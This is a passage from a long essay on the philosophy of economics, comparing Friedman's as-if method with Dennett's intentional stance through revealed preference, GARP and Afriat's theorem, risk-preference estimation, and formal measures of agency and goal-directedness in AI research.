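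Ross and Friedman differ more sharply over what exists. Ross (2012), in *The Economic Agent*, agrees with Mäki that Friedman took consumers, firms and prices to be familiar things and doubted only that economic theory describes them truly. Ross thinks the theory is about abstractions that happen to have everyday names. People know their salary from their payslips, but economists define income as the most that someone could have spent last year and still ended it as wealthy as they began. Although people don't come across this kind of income in daily life, nobody concludes that incomes are fictions. Ross wants economists to think of agents in the same way.

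### An agent need not be a person

Ross defines an economic agent as a "reference point for ascription of a utility function". A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. An agent has one only if it can compare any two options and its preferences are not circular. The definition does not mention a human body or life.

Economists already apply the intentional stance widely. Their agents may be households, firms or groups of neurons, and some macroeconomic models treat a country's whole population as one agent. But in general equilibrium theory, which models all the markets of an economy together, participants rank every possible state of the world and never change their minds. People do change their minds, so if a new utility function means a new agent, one person is a succession of agents over a lifetime.

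Ross traces the idea that agents are people to the nineteenth century. The economist William Stanley Jevons described an agent that sought pleasant sensations and so was human, though he meant only the side of a person concerned with "lower" wants. In the 1930s and 1940s, Paul Samuelson tried to do without agents by starting from the total demand for goods, which economists can observe. Ross thinks economists had good reasons to bring the agent back. Game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose, needs players with different aims and options. Economists who advise governments also have to ask how particular people will fare, since that is what most people care about.

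Behavioural economists have found that people reverse their preferences as time passes and choose differently when an experimenter rewords the same options. These findings refute the standard theory of agents only if the standard example of an agent is a whole adult person. Behavioural economists also count firms and parts of brains as agents, but only as extensions of the human case. Ross thinks the theory applies most naturally to large groups, and that applying it to one person is the extension. His view protects the theory from the experiments, but it also means that an economist who wants to say anything about a particular person must first show that the person behaves like a single agent for long enough.

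### Judging one choice by many others

On a crude version of revealed preference, anyone who buys an insurance policy must prefer having it, so no purchase can leave the buyer worse off. *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance* (Harrison and Ross, 2023) proposes replacing this approach with a numerical version of Dennett's method. According to *Models of Risk Preferences* (Harrison and Ross, 2023), an economist first forms a view of a person's attitude to risk, their beliefs about the risks and the options open to them. The economist then works out what the person should choose and compares this with what they do choose. Matching choices count as welfare gains, and the rest count as losses.

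Economists infer a person's attitude to risk from a long series of choices between lotteries, and they have to separate two kinds of caution. Under expected utility theory, a cautious person gets less and less extra value from each additional pound. Under a rival theory, rank-dependent utility, a person may also be pessimistic, giving the better outcomes less weight than their probabilities warrant.

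Suppose Ann values money by its square root and doesn't adjust probabilities. Ben values every pound equally but squares the probability of the better prize, so he treats a 50 per cent chance as 25 per cent. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that someone values as much as the gamble. For an even chance of £100 or nothing, Ann's expected utility is 0.5 × √100 = 5, so her certainty equivalent is 5² = £25. Ben's is also 0.25 × 100 = £25. Their certainty equivalents are the same for any lottery that offers one prize or nothing. If the worse outcome in the even gamble is £36, however, Ann's certainty equivalent is 8² = £64, while Ben's is 36 + 0.25 × 64 = £52.

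If both give up this second lottery for a sure £58, the economist concludes that Ann has lost £6 and Ben has gained £6. Since they made the same choice here, the economist can tell that Ann made a mistake only from their other choices.

People's choices are noisy, and Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*, set out a standard way of allowing for this. They rescale utilities so that the best prize in a pair of options counts as 1 and the worst as 0, then take the difference in expected utility between the options, *d*. The probability that a person chooses the better option is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/*μ*)), where *μ* measures how erratic the person is. For Ann's choice between the lottery and £58, *d* is about 0.096. If her *μ* is 0.1, she picks the lottery 72 per cent of the time and mistakenly takes the £58 otherwise. If the sure sum is only £40,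 she picks the lottery more than 98 per cent of the time, because in this model mistakes are rarer when they lose more expected utility.

The economist looks for the attitude to risk and the *μ* that make a person's whole series of choices most probable. The result is often uncertain. In one experiment by Harrison and Ross, the rank-dependent model fitted subject 22's choices slightly better than expected utility theory did, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 10 per cent of the time if expected utility theory were correct. Harrison and Ross classed between 50 and 67 per cent of the 193 subjects as following expected utility theory, depending on how strong they required the contrary evidence to be.

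Such decisions affect the verdicts on welfare. An economist who mistook Ben for Ann would count his £6 gain as a loss. Harrison and Ross report simulations by Brian Monroe in which such mistakes mostly changed the size of a gain or loss, and less often its direction. They now recommend using the rank-dependent model for everyone, since it includes expected utility theory as a special case. Gao and colleagues also base each subject's estimate partly on the other subjects' choices. When someone's own choices provide little information, the estimate moves towards what is typical of the group, so part of what the economist ascribes to that person comes from other people's choices.

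### The investment trial

The experiment with 193 subjects began with a South African investment company. Many of its customers bought sensible funds and then sold them when prices fell, and the company hoped that an interactive presentation of each fund's history would help. Harrison and Ross tested the presentation on employees of the University of Cape Town. Each subject made 50 choices between lotteries and also divided 65 rand among eight simulated funds, which paid out according to a simulated market. A randomly chosen group used the presentation before investing, and the rest saw only basic figures.

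For each subject, the economists worked out the best way to divide the money given that person's attitude to risk. They defined the welfare loss as the certainty equivalent of this best portfolio minus that of the portfolio the person had chosen. They could do this for 174 people. The best plan was always to put everything into the two stock funds, and on average people put most of their money there, but not all.

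To allow for uncertainty in their estimates, Harrison and Ross repeated the comparison 500 times with different plausible values. The group that used the interactive material had the lower average welfare loss every time. The average difference was R57.28, about five US dollars, and was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in 392 of the 500 comparisons. Subjects whose choices fitted the rank-dependent model benefited most.

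These figures depend on treating the lottery choices as the better guide to what people want. Someone might be happy to gamble in a laboratory and still prefer to be careful with investments. Harrison and Ross answer that lottery choices are a more direct and less noisy sign of someone's attitude to risk. They add that economists can't recognize mistakes at all without assuming that this attitude carries over to some extent between settings.

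The calculation of the best portfolio also assumes that investors' beliefs about the funds match the historical returns. This is closer to Friedman's assumption of full information than to Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs. An investor who wrongly thought shares were riskier than they are could have chosen sensibly given that belief, and the calculation would still record a loss. Counting that loss makes sense in a trial of teaching material meant to correct such beliefs, but the loss does not show that the investor was irrational.

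### Are preferences like electrons?

In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List think that preferences are more than patterns. They define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs only redescribe what people do. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real in the way electrons are, although nobody observes them directly.

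Dietrich and List argue mainly against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who held that choices are the only proper evidence for an economic theory and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that sciences keep acquiring new kinds of evidence, as physicists did when they found ways to detect the Higgs boson, so economists have no reason to rule out what people say or what happens in their brains as evidence. A theory can also be about more than the evidence for it, as when archaeologists dig up pots and pans to learn how people lived. Even if choices were all anyone could observe, it would not follow that nothing else exists.

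These are good arguments against Gul and Pesendorfer but weak ones against Ross, because he too counts speech as evidence and thinks that preferences are real. In a book review, *Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde, The Mind Under the Axioms*, Ross (2020) approved of staying as close to revealed preference as possible without insisting that preferences are only summaries of observed choices. He disagrees with Dietrich and List about where preferences are. For Ross, a preference is more like the lorry's centre of gravity than like an electron, which is a part of whatever contains it.

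The comparison with electrons makes even this gap look wider than it is. Dietrich and List do not identify preferences with brain processes, and they oppose economists who want to replace talk of preferences with neuroscience. They favour a form of functionalism, on which a state counts as a preference if it plays the right role in moving an agent to act, whatever it consists of. Ross could accept nearly all of this. He would add only that the role may be played by Carol as a whole, in her surroundings, rather than by a separate state inside her.

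### Two pizzerias

Francesco Guala rejects both labels. In *Preferences*, he starts from the problem, illustrated by the walker's umbrella, that one choice can fit different preferences. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but thinks it is closed, so he goes to Pizza Bella Napoli, which Vincent prefers. A preference therefore cannot simply be a choice. A behaviourist might add Tony's belief to the circumstances of his choice, but then has to explain what a belief is in terms of behaviour. One can infer beliefs from behaviour only if one already knows the preferences, which are what the behaviourist was trying to explain.

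Harrison and Ross accept that ascribing beliefs involves assumptions about preferences, and vice versa, but deny that this circularity is vicious. An interpreter ascribes beliefs and preferences together and revises both as more evidence comes in. If Tony walks past Vesuvio, sees that it is open and goes in, the interpreter learns something about both. This is a good answer, but it gives up the original behaviourist hope of doing without psychological concepts.

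Guala himself takes preferences to be dispositions to choose, which depend on beliefs and which very different mechanisms can produce. He compares them to fitness in biology. For example, suppose the three members of a committee rank three plans in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the committee votes on two plans at a time, its preferences are circular, although no member's are. A person can also have circular preferences, but the explanation will be quite different, and no theory of human psychology will cover both.

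This could easily be functionalism under another name, since functionalists also allow many mechanisms. Guala objects that Dietrich and List's definition makes the economists' quarrel look like a misunderstanding. Behavioural economists want their colleagues to study the psychology behind choices, whereas functionalists try to understand the mind without studying the mechanisms underneath. Guala's description of the quarrel is fair, but the quarrel is about how economists should do research. Dietrich and List could agree with all of it and still say that a disposition which moves someone to act is a mental state.

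### Can a pattern explain a choice?

Some philosophers have recently defended the behavioural reading on the grounds that the preferences in economic models are too detailed to be states of mind. For example, a woman might cycle to work on most days but take the bus when she has to give a talk. To ascribe a consistent ranking to her, an economist must distinguish cycling on an ordinary day from cycling on the day of a talk, and do the same for the bus. But on an ordinary morning she just thinks that she likes cycling. The model would therefore rarely apply to anyone if it described conscious attitudes, but this problem does not arise if it describes only choices.

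Critics of this defence reply that a mental state need not be conscious. Her preference could be the whole mechanism that responds to talks on some days and lies idle on others. Defenders answer that leaving the mechanism out is simpler, because adding it explains nothing more. The critics then suppose that an economist has watched her only on ordinary days. "She always prefers cycling" fits all the observed choices, but it is false of the mechanism, since she would take the bus if she had a talk to give. The mentalist reading therefore commits the economist to more than the observed choices. However, a behaviourist can make the same commitment by counting the choices she would make as well as those she has made. According to Ross, Samuelson meant his utility functions to cover hypothetical behaviour too.

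Defenders of the behavioural reading handle Tony's case by describing options as the chooser sees them. They count two options as different whenever a feature the chooser believes is present would change the choice. The critics object that a feature changes a choice only if the chooser cares about it, so this rule reintroduces preferences without naming them. The defenders can fairly reply that observers can find out which features change a choice without knowing why. But the rule still relies on beliefs, so the defenders' view is behaviourist only about preferences.

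The other standing objection is that preferences cannot explain choices causally. If a preference is a pattern in someone's choices, then "she took the bus because she preferred it" seems to mean that she took the bus because she took the bus. Harrison and Ross partly accept this, agreeing with the economist Ken Binmore that it is misleading to call a preference the cause of a choice. But they add that the earlier behaviour on which the ascription is based can be part of the causal background of a new choice. *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* goes further and gives conditions under which a behavioural preference can explain causally, for instance when many different inner processes could produce it. If a hundred firms cut their output after a tax, an economist can use "they prefer more profit to less" to infer what would have happened under a different tax, however each manager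 decides. But the preference does not explain why a particular manager responds to profit at all, which requires knowing the mechanism behind that manager's decisions.

An economist can thus go further than Friedman, who is silent about what is real, without claiming that people calculate. Suppose an economist says that both the manager who keeps a spreadsheet of marginal costs and the one who copies her neighbour prefer more profit to less. If this meant that they calculate, it would be true only of the first. If a preference is a real pattern or a disposition, the claim may be true of both, depending on what they would do in other circumstances. Suppose the copier learns that her neighbour is losing money. If she keeps copying him and has no other reason to do so, the economist should withdraw the claim about her, however well it fitted her past output. If she looks for a more profitable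 firm to copy, she does prefer more profit, although she has never worked out a marginal cost.

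## What stops either method from fitting any behaviour at all?

Anyone who is free to choose both the beliefs and the desires they attribute to a person can make any behaviour look rational. An economist who does not want to withdraw the claim about the copying manager can say that she cares more about resembling her neighbour than about profit, so it is rational for her to accept the losses. Or he can keep her desire for profit and say that she expects the neighbour's luck to improve.

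Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, proved that expected utility can fit any behaviour when the analyst knows nothing about what a person wants or believes. Suppose an analyst with no such knowledge records the weather each day and whether a walker carried an umbrella. The analyst assigns a utility of 1 to carrying the umbrella in rain or leaving it at home in sunshine, and 0 to anything else. The analyst then assumes that the walker put the chance of rain at 3/4 on days when they carried the umbrella and 1/4 on days when they didn't. What the walker did then has an expected utility of 3/4 every day, against 1/4 for the alternative. This works even for someone who carried an umbrella only in sunshine, because the analyst chooses the beliefs to match the walker's actions, regardless of the actual weather.

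Zambrano adds that the theory becomes testable again once the analyst makes further assumptions about the walker. Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs is one such assumption. If the walker has seen a clear sky, she ought to believe that it is dry, so an interpreter who follows the rule can't say that she expected rain just because she took an umbrella.

### The lectern

Dennett raised this problem against himself in *True Believers*. One could treat the lectern in a lecture room as a fully rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is. If one correct prediction were enough to make the lectern an intentional system, everything would be an intentional system.

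Dennett answered that ascribing a belief and desire to the lectern gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its belief and desire to fit. With a chess computer, we can use the stance to rule out most moves in advance, because most positions allow a great many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen sensible ones. If six out of thirty moves are sensible in each position, a machine that moved at random would make a sensible move a fifth of the time, and would make ten in a row about once in ten million attempts.

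How much the intentional stance adds depends on what the predictor already knows. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths, so Dennett could protect his water pump by making another path more obvious. The explanation was useful to Dennett, but a physicist would have learned nothing from it. Dennett still holds that how well the stance works is an objective fact.

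### Friedman's protections

Friedman faced a more general version of the problem. If one hypothesis fits the available evidence, he wrote, infinitely many do. For example, if a tax on a product raises its price by exactly the amount of the tax, the market may be competitive, with firms that will supply any quantity at a constant price. It may also be a competitive market with a sloping supply curve that happened to shift at the same time, or a monopoly facing demand of a particular shape. More evidence can rule out some explanations but never leave only one. Friedman thought the choice among those remaining had to be partly arbitrary, though economists broadly agree in preferring hypotheses that are simple and "fruitful", meaning that they give precise predictions about a wide range of cases and suggest further research.

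Friedman held that economists should reject a hypothesis whose predictions fail frequently, or more often than a rival's, and should have great confidence only in one that has survived many opportunities to fail. This test requires economists to fix in advance which phenomena the hypothesis is meant to predict. When the manager missed a rise in price, the as-if hypothesis's prediction of output was much further off than its prediction of profit. An economist who decides afterwards that the hypothesis was only about profit has given it no real opportunity to fail.

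Friedman also warned against theories that become tautologies. He thought part of any theory is a language, which works like a filing system and makes no claims about the world. The headings "supply" and "demand" are useful for ordinary consumer goods because few factors belong under both. They are less useful for the stock market, where a rumour about a new tax on profits could go under either. Friedman complained that economists had retreated into refining the language because they found their hypotheses hard to test. "Everyone maximizes utility" makes no claim about the world until someone says what utility depends on.

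### Testing a shopper

Even without knowing a shopper's tastes, economists can limit what her utility depends on by assuming that she prefers more to less and that her tastes stay the same between purchases. Suppose there are two goods, and (2,1) means two units of the first and one of the second. Their prices are 2 and 1 on Monday, and 1 and 2 on Tuesday.

| | Cost of (2,1) | Cost of (1,2) | She buys |
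|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | 4 | (2,1) |
| Tuesday | 4 | 5 | (1,2) |

On Monday she could have bought (1,2) and had 1 left over to buy more of either good. If she was maximizing utility, she must prefer (2,1) to (1,2). By the same reasoning, her choice on Tuesday means she must prefer (1,2) to (2,1). No utility function can satisfy both conditions.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out circles like this one, however many purchases they involve. Buying a bundle reveals a preference for it over any other that would have cost the same or less at that day's prices, and the preference is strict if the other would have cost less. Under GARP, no chain of these preferences can lead back to its start if any link is strict.

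Anyone who maximizes a utility function that increases with the amount of each good will satisfy GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse. If a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a continuous, increasing utility function that every purchase in the record maximizes. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, describe GARP as the only consequence of this kind of utility maximization, because a record that satisfies GARP cannot contradict the claim that the buyer maximizes such a function.

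Afriat's theorem turns the question into one about numbers. Each purchase *t* gets a utility *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ, which one can think of as the value of an extra unit of money at that moment. The record passes if one can choose these numbers so that, for every pair of purchases,

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at *t*'s prices − cost of bundle *t* at *t*'s prices).

For the shopper, the difference in brackets is 4 − 5 = −1 both times. Tuesday's utility must therefore be at most Monday's utility minus Monday's λ, and Monday's utility must be at most Tuesday's utility minus Tuesday's λ. Together, these conditions require the two λs to sum to zero or less, which is impossible because both are positive.

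The violation disappears if she swaps the two bundles, buying (1,2) on Monday and (2,1) on Tuesday. Each day she spends 4 and the other bundle would have cost 5, so neither purchase shows which bundle she prefers. Afriat's method also provides a utility function that fits both purchases, the smaller of 2*a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are the quantities of the first and second goods. On Monday, a bundle costs 2*a* + *b*, so nobody with 4 to spend can get a utility above 4, and (1,2) gives exactly 4. The same argument works for (2,1) on Tuesday.

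Afriat later proposed a measure of how badly a record violates GARP. Under this measure, a purchase reveals a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent. The efficiency index is the largest *e* at which the record satisfies this weaker version of GARP. In the original example, the shopper spent 5 both times, and the rejected bundle would have cost 4. When *e* falls to 0.8, neither preference is strict, so the index is 0.8. According to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), this has become the most common measure of how close people's choices are to perfect rationality. But *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can be 1 even though the record violates GARP, if a rejected bundle would have cost exactly as much as the chosen one.

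The theory thus makes predictions that could fail, as Friedman required, but they may be weak. Once the shopper has bought (2,1) on Monday, GARP implies that on Tuesday, with 5 to spend, she will buy less than 1⅔ units of the second good. This rules out only a third of the ways she could spend the money. If she divided her 5 between the goods at random on both days, she would violate GARP only one time in nine.

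Adding more goods makes the test weaker still. In an example from *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026), about 82 per cent of all possible pairs of purchases pass with two goods and about 95 per cent with three. Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, this share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as goods are added, provided that relative prices keep varying and do not become extreme. A shopper can fail the test only by spending unusually heavily on particular goods, and when there are many goods, almost every way of dividing a budget spreads it thinly. A few supermarket trips that satisfy GARP may therefore be very weak evidence that the customer is maximising utility.

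The assumption that the shopper prefers more to less is also essential. Without it, any record of purchases would pass the test, because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles maximizes her utility whatever she buys.

### Utility over whole histories

Afriat's test also treats (1,2) on Monday and (1,2) on Tuesday as the same bundle. If the shopper may value them differently, her two purchases no longer conflict. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), used a general form of this point to question an argument about advanced AI.

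A policy specifies what a system does after every possible history of events. For any policy, we can define a utility function *U*(*h*, *a*) that equals 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score, so the policy maximizes *U*. The inconsistent shopper gets 1 for buying (2,1) on Monday and 1 for buying (1,2) on Tuesday after Monday's purchase, which is the highest possible total.

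This follows the same steps as the argument about the lectern.

| Step | The lectern | Shah's construction |
|---|---|---|
| Note what the system does | It stays where it is | It does *a* after *h* |
| Ascribe a desire to match | To stay where it is | To do *a* after *h* |
| Work out what a rational agent would do | Stay | Do *a* |
| Compare this with the behaviour | Correct | Correct |

Shah's construction is even emptier than Dennett's example. Dennett's story about the lectern was useless, but it could be wrong. Suppose a porter pushes the lectern into the corridor, and it stays there. An agent that wanted above all to be in the lecture room would try to get back, so the ascription has failed. *U* can't fail in this way, since it gives a score of 1 to whatever the lectern does in the corridor. Nobody can write down *U* for the corridor without already knowing what the lectern does there.

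Limiting what utility may depend on makes the test meaningful again. *A simple toy coherence theorem* does this for agents that care only about the state they end up in. An agent's choices can then be inconsistent, as the shopper's were. If they are consistent, the agent's policy is optimal for some set of values for the final states that doesn't value them all equally. But somebody has to decide that only final states matter. A traveller who pays for three trains and ends up where she started has wasted her money if she cares only about where she ends up, but not if she likes trains.

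### Agents and devices

Dennett's answer to the lectern example was that ascribing beliefs and desires must improve our predictions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this requirement into a calculation that compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. A "device" model predicts what the system does directly from what it senses. An "agent" model specifies a goal and predicts the actions that would best achieve it. The observer gives each kind of model a probability of one half, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of whichever kind gave the higher probability to what the system did.

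They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device model predicts each move from the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 situations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible sets of rules. The agent model assumes that the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons and usually steps along a shortest path to it. Both models allow for errors. The scores below are the negative natural logarithm of the probability each model gave to the whole path, so a lower score means a better fit.

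| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

On the direct path to the magenta balloon, the triangle's moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent model as under the device model. The roundabout route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it gave stronger evidence for an agent, nearly 100,000 to 1. This is because the blue balloon is hard to reach, which outweighed the wasted steps.

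The random path shows a limitation of comparing only two models. The observer ends up 92 per cent confident that the triangle is a device because the device model predicts the path slightly less badly than the other model. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 138.6, which is better than either model, so neither captures a pattern in the path.

The observer also has to decide which goals an agent may have. On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to a different one. The device model scores 64.5. An agent model with one fixed goal scores 92.1, so the triangle looks like a device. If the observer allows agents to change their goals occasionally, the agent model scores 30.3, and the triangle looks like an agent.

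### Counting the length of the description

Both models of the lectern predict perfectly that it will stay put, so if each starts with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule leaves them there. Dennett's answer was that ascribing beliefs and desires to the lectern adds nothing, but an observer using Bayes' rule will prefer the plainer description only if it starts with a higher probability. Orseau and colleagues discuss a standard way of doing this, in which a model that takes *ℓ* bits to describe starts with a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*). The most credible model is then the one with the smallest message length, which, as in Gładziejewski's comparison of patterns, is the length of the model plus the bits still needed to record the behaviour.

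Recording the moves on the magenta path takes about 26 bits with the device model and 16 with the agent model, so the agent model keeps its advantage only if describing the agent takes less than 10 bits more than describing the device. Orseau and colleagues apply the same reasoning informally to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One can describe its policy network, which proposes moves, as a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers or by saying that it wants to win. For a thermostat, by contrast, the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature", which may be why people disagree about whether a thermostat has goals.

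Shah's utility function fails by this standard. Writing it down requires listing what the system does after every history, and that list is already a complete device model. Adding that the system maximizes the function only makes the message longer. An intentional description of the lectern also fails, because "it doesn't move" is shorter than any account of its beliefs and desires.

But message length depends on the language of the description. In a sufficiently powerful programming language, a device model can contain a small program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, however much behaviour there is to explain. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalizing models for computing time as well. But if this penalty applies to planning in device models and not in agent models, everything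 may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of the goal's description. An observer can't determine from the system's behaviour whether doubling is right.

Their experiments were also small. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) builds on the idea in more complex environments and takes into account what happens inside the system.

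### What if the system may believe anything?

The triangle had only four possible goals, and the observer knew the layout of its world. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) removed both restrictions. In this framework, an observer interprets a system by imagining a world that the system believes it is in and a condition for success. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of succeeding at least once in that world.

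Every system has at least one permissible interpretation. A deterministic system always responds to the same history in the same way. For any such system, the observer can imagine a world in which any other behaviour would make success impossible, so the system's behaviour is the only best one. A system that acts partly at random can't be the only best one, because it is a mixture of deterministic systems that would do equally well.

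McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge to the approach of *Agents and Devices*. If being optimal for some goal makes something an agent, then agents have no distinctive behaviour that an observer could look for. The theorem doesn't refute the results about the triangle, but it shows how much they depend on the short list of goals and the known map.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't rank interpretations, so it leaves out Dennett's point that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and computation, which can change what the best behaviour is. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the technical companion, includes an example based on an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, the driver must take the second of two identical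 exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gives him a 1 in 4 chance of getting home. Random behaviour can therefore be the only optimal behaviour for a driver with no memory, but an observer has to know how good the driver's memory is to recognise this.

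### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether something is an agent always depends on the observer's choices. It cites Friedman for the point that one can treat any system with outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from numerical rewards, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, just as complete indifference is consistent with any choice the shopper makes.

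Abel and colleagues identify four choices an observer has to make, all of which they consider arbitrary. They call a full set of these choices a reference frame. The observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, for instance whether a stick is part of the person using it. The observer also has to choose what makes a goal meaningful, which changes in behaviour count as adapting, and which causes to consider when asking whether the system is the source of its own actions.

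"Arbitrary" seems too strong for the third choice. Allowing the triangle to change its goals improved the agent model's score from 92.1 to 30.3 and added only a little complexity, so an observer who wants to predict that path has a good reason to allow it. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could turn Dennett's idea of usefulness into a rule for choosing frames by their predictive power, though they do not work one out. Such a rule would still need to specify which predictions count. For example, the device model may be best for predicting the triangle's next move, but asking which balloon the triangle wants may work better for predicting where it will be in fifty moves.

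## Why should ascribed rationality predict anything, and how accurate is it?

An observer might correctly predict where the triangle goes by assuming that it wants the magenta balloon, but without an explanation of why that worked, the observer has no reason to expect the next prediction to succeed. Friedman and Dennett both argued that such predictions work because a selection process has already removed the systems that behave badly, or never produced them.

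### Firms that run out of money

Friedman argued that a firm is unlikely to stay in business for long unless it comes close to maximizing its returns. The immediate cause of its behaviour could be "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". If the firm happens to do what a well-informed maximizer would do, it prospers and can expand. Otherwise, it loses resources and survives only while someone outside supplies more. An economist can therefore accept the as-if hypothesis largely because it summarizes what a firm must do to survive.

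Friedman trusts the billiard hypothesis for a similar reason. Players who could not somehow reach the same result as the calculation would not be experts. This is nearly true by definition, since people call a player an expert only after seeing the shots go in. The argument supports predictions about the kind of table where the player earned that reputation, but gives little support for predictions about other kinds.

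Friedman cited an earlier evolutionary account of firms, the economist Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), which was more cautious than his own. Alchian pointed out that a firm survives by making a profit, even if it isn't the largest possible. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as someone wins a race even if all the runners loaf. The manager who earned 600 when she could have earned 625 would slowly fall behind her competitors, but not if they all used the same outdated price list.

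Long survival is weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and in each pair one player would have been ahead the whole time. A firm that has lasted a century may also have been lucky, and nobody can tell without knowing how many firms started.

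Selection can still make a population predictable when its members have no foresight. In another of Alchian's examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where travellers will still be driving after a few hours. If the stations move to another road, the traffic pattern changes, although no traveller has changed course.

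The same reasoning applies to the dispute over Lester's survey. Suppose wages rise and every businessman truthfully says he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that use less labour relative to machinery now have lower costs, so more of them survive. If fifty firms use ten workers per machine and fifty use six, the average is eight. If ten of the labour-heavy firms close, the average among the survivors falls to about 7.8. The marginal theory's prediction is then correct even though the businessmen's answers are true. This is a better argument against the questionnaires than Friedman's joke about octogenarians, but it defends only predictions about the whole set of firms. Alchian said explicitly that such a prediction does not imply any particular firm will change.

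Selection also requires somebody to have tried the right course of action. If no traveller had taken the road with petrol, they would all have stopped. Alchian thought economists might be "pushing [their] luck too far" if they assumed that firms would converge on what they would have done with perfect foresight, because the market can select only from what firms actually do.

### Dennett's short answer

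Dennett divided the question of why the intentional stance works into an easy question and a hard one. His answer to the easy one is that evolution designed people to believe and want what they ought to, and an engineer did something similar for the thermostat. The hard one is how the machinery achieves this. An engineer can answer that for a thermostat, but for people, Dennett wrote in 1981, "We just do not know."

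Dennett called the evolutionary answer true but "strikingly uninformative", because it fits very different accounts of what produces behaviour. A behaviourist in the tradition of B. F. Skinner would say that "she wants some ice cream" is shorthand for a long history in which eating ice cream had rewarding effects. Fodor would look for something like a sentence in her brain. The stance could work equally well either way, just as Friedman's hypothesis could hold whether managers act from habit or by luck.

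The two appeals to selection differ in what selection produces. A firm might survive because it has always made 20 units and the price happens to have stayed at 50. Its survival doesn't imply that it would make 25 at a price of 60. Evolution selected for brains that pick up relevant facts and act on them, and a broker can use that ability in situations our ancestors never faced, such as ordering 500 shares of General Motors. Dennett's explanation therefore supports predictions about new behaviour in a way that Friedman's does not, provided that the ability works in the new setting.

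Dennett seems to overstate the case when he says that our evolutionary history "guarantees" that using the stance on people is a safe bet. Alchian's point about races also applies to animals, since an ancestor only had to reason better than its rivals, or well enough to leave offspring. Evolution gives a reason to expect fairly good reasoning about matters that affected survival, but much less reason to expect the perfect rationality that Dennett told predictors to start from.

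### Shoppers who choose at random

Some predictions succeed without either selection or good reasoning. The economist Gary Becker showed this in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), where he asked why people buy less of something when its price rises. The usual answer is that they are maximizing utility. According to Peck (2004), Becker considered two kinds of irrational consumer, one who repeats past choices and one who chooses at random, and found that demand still falls in both cases.

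Suppose many shoppers each have £60 to spend on bread at £2 a loaf and milk at £1 a bottle. Each spends the whole sum but picks a combination at random, with every point on the budget line equally likely. Bread purchases range from 0 to 30 loaves, so the average is 15 loaves and 30 bottles of milk. If the price of bread rises to £3, the average falls to 10 loaves, because £60 now buys at most 20.

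Part of that fall occurs because the shoppers are poorer, so economists usually compensate for the lost purchasing power. If each shopper gets an extra £15, just enough to keep the old average purchase affordable, the most bread anyone can buy is 25 loaves and the average is 12.5, still below 15. The average is lower because the range of things the shoppers can afford has shifted away from bread, not because they have become more sensible.

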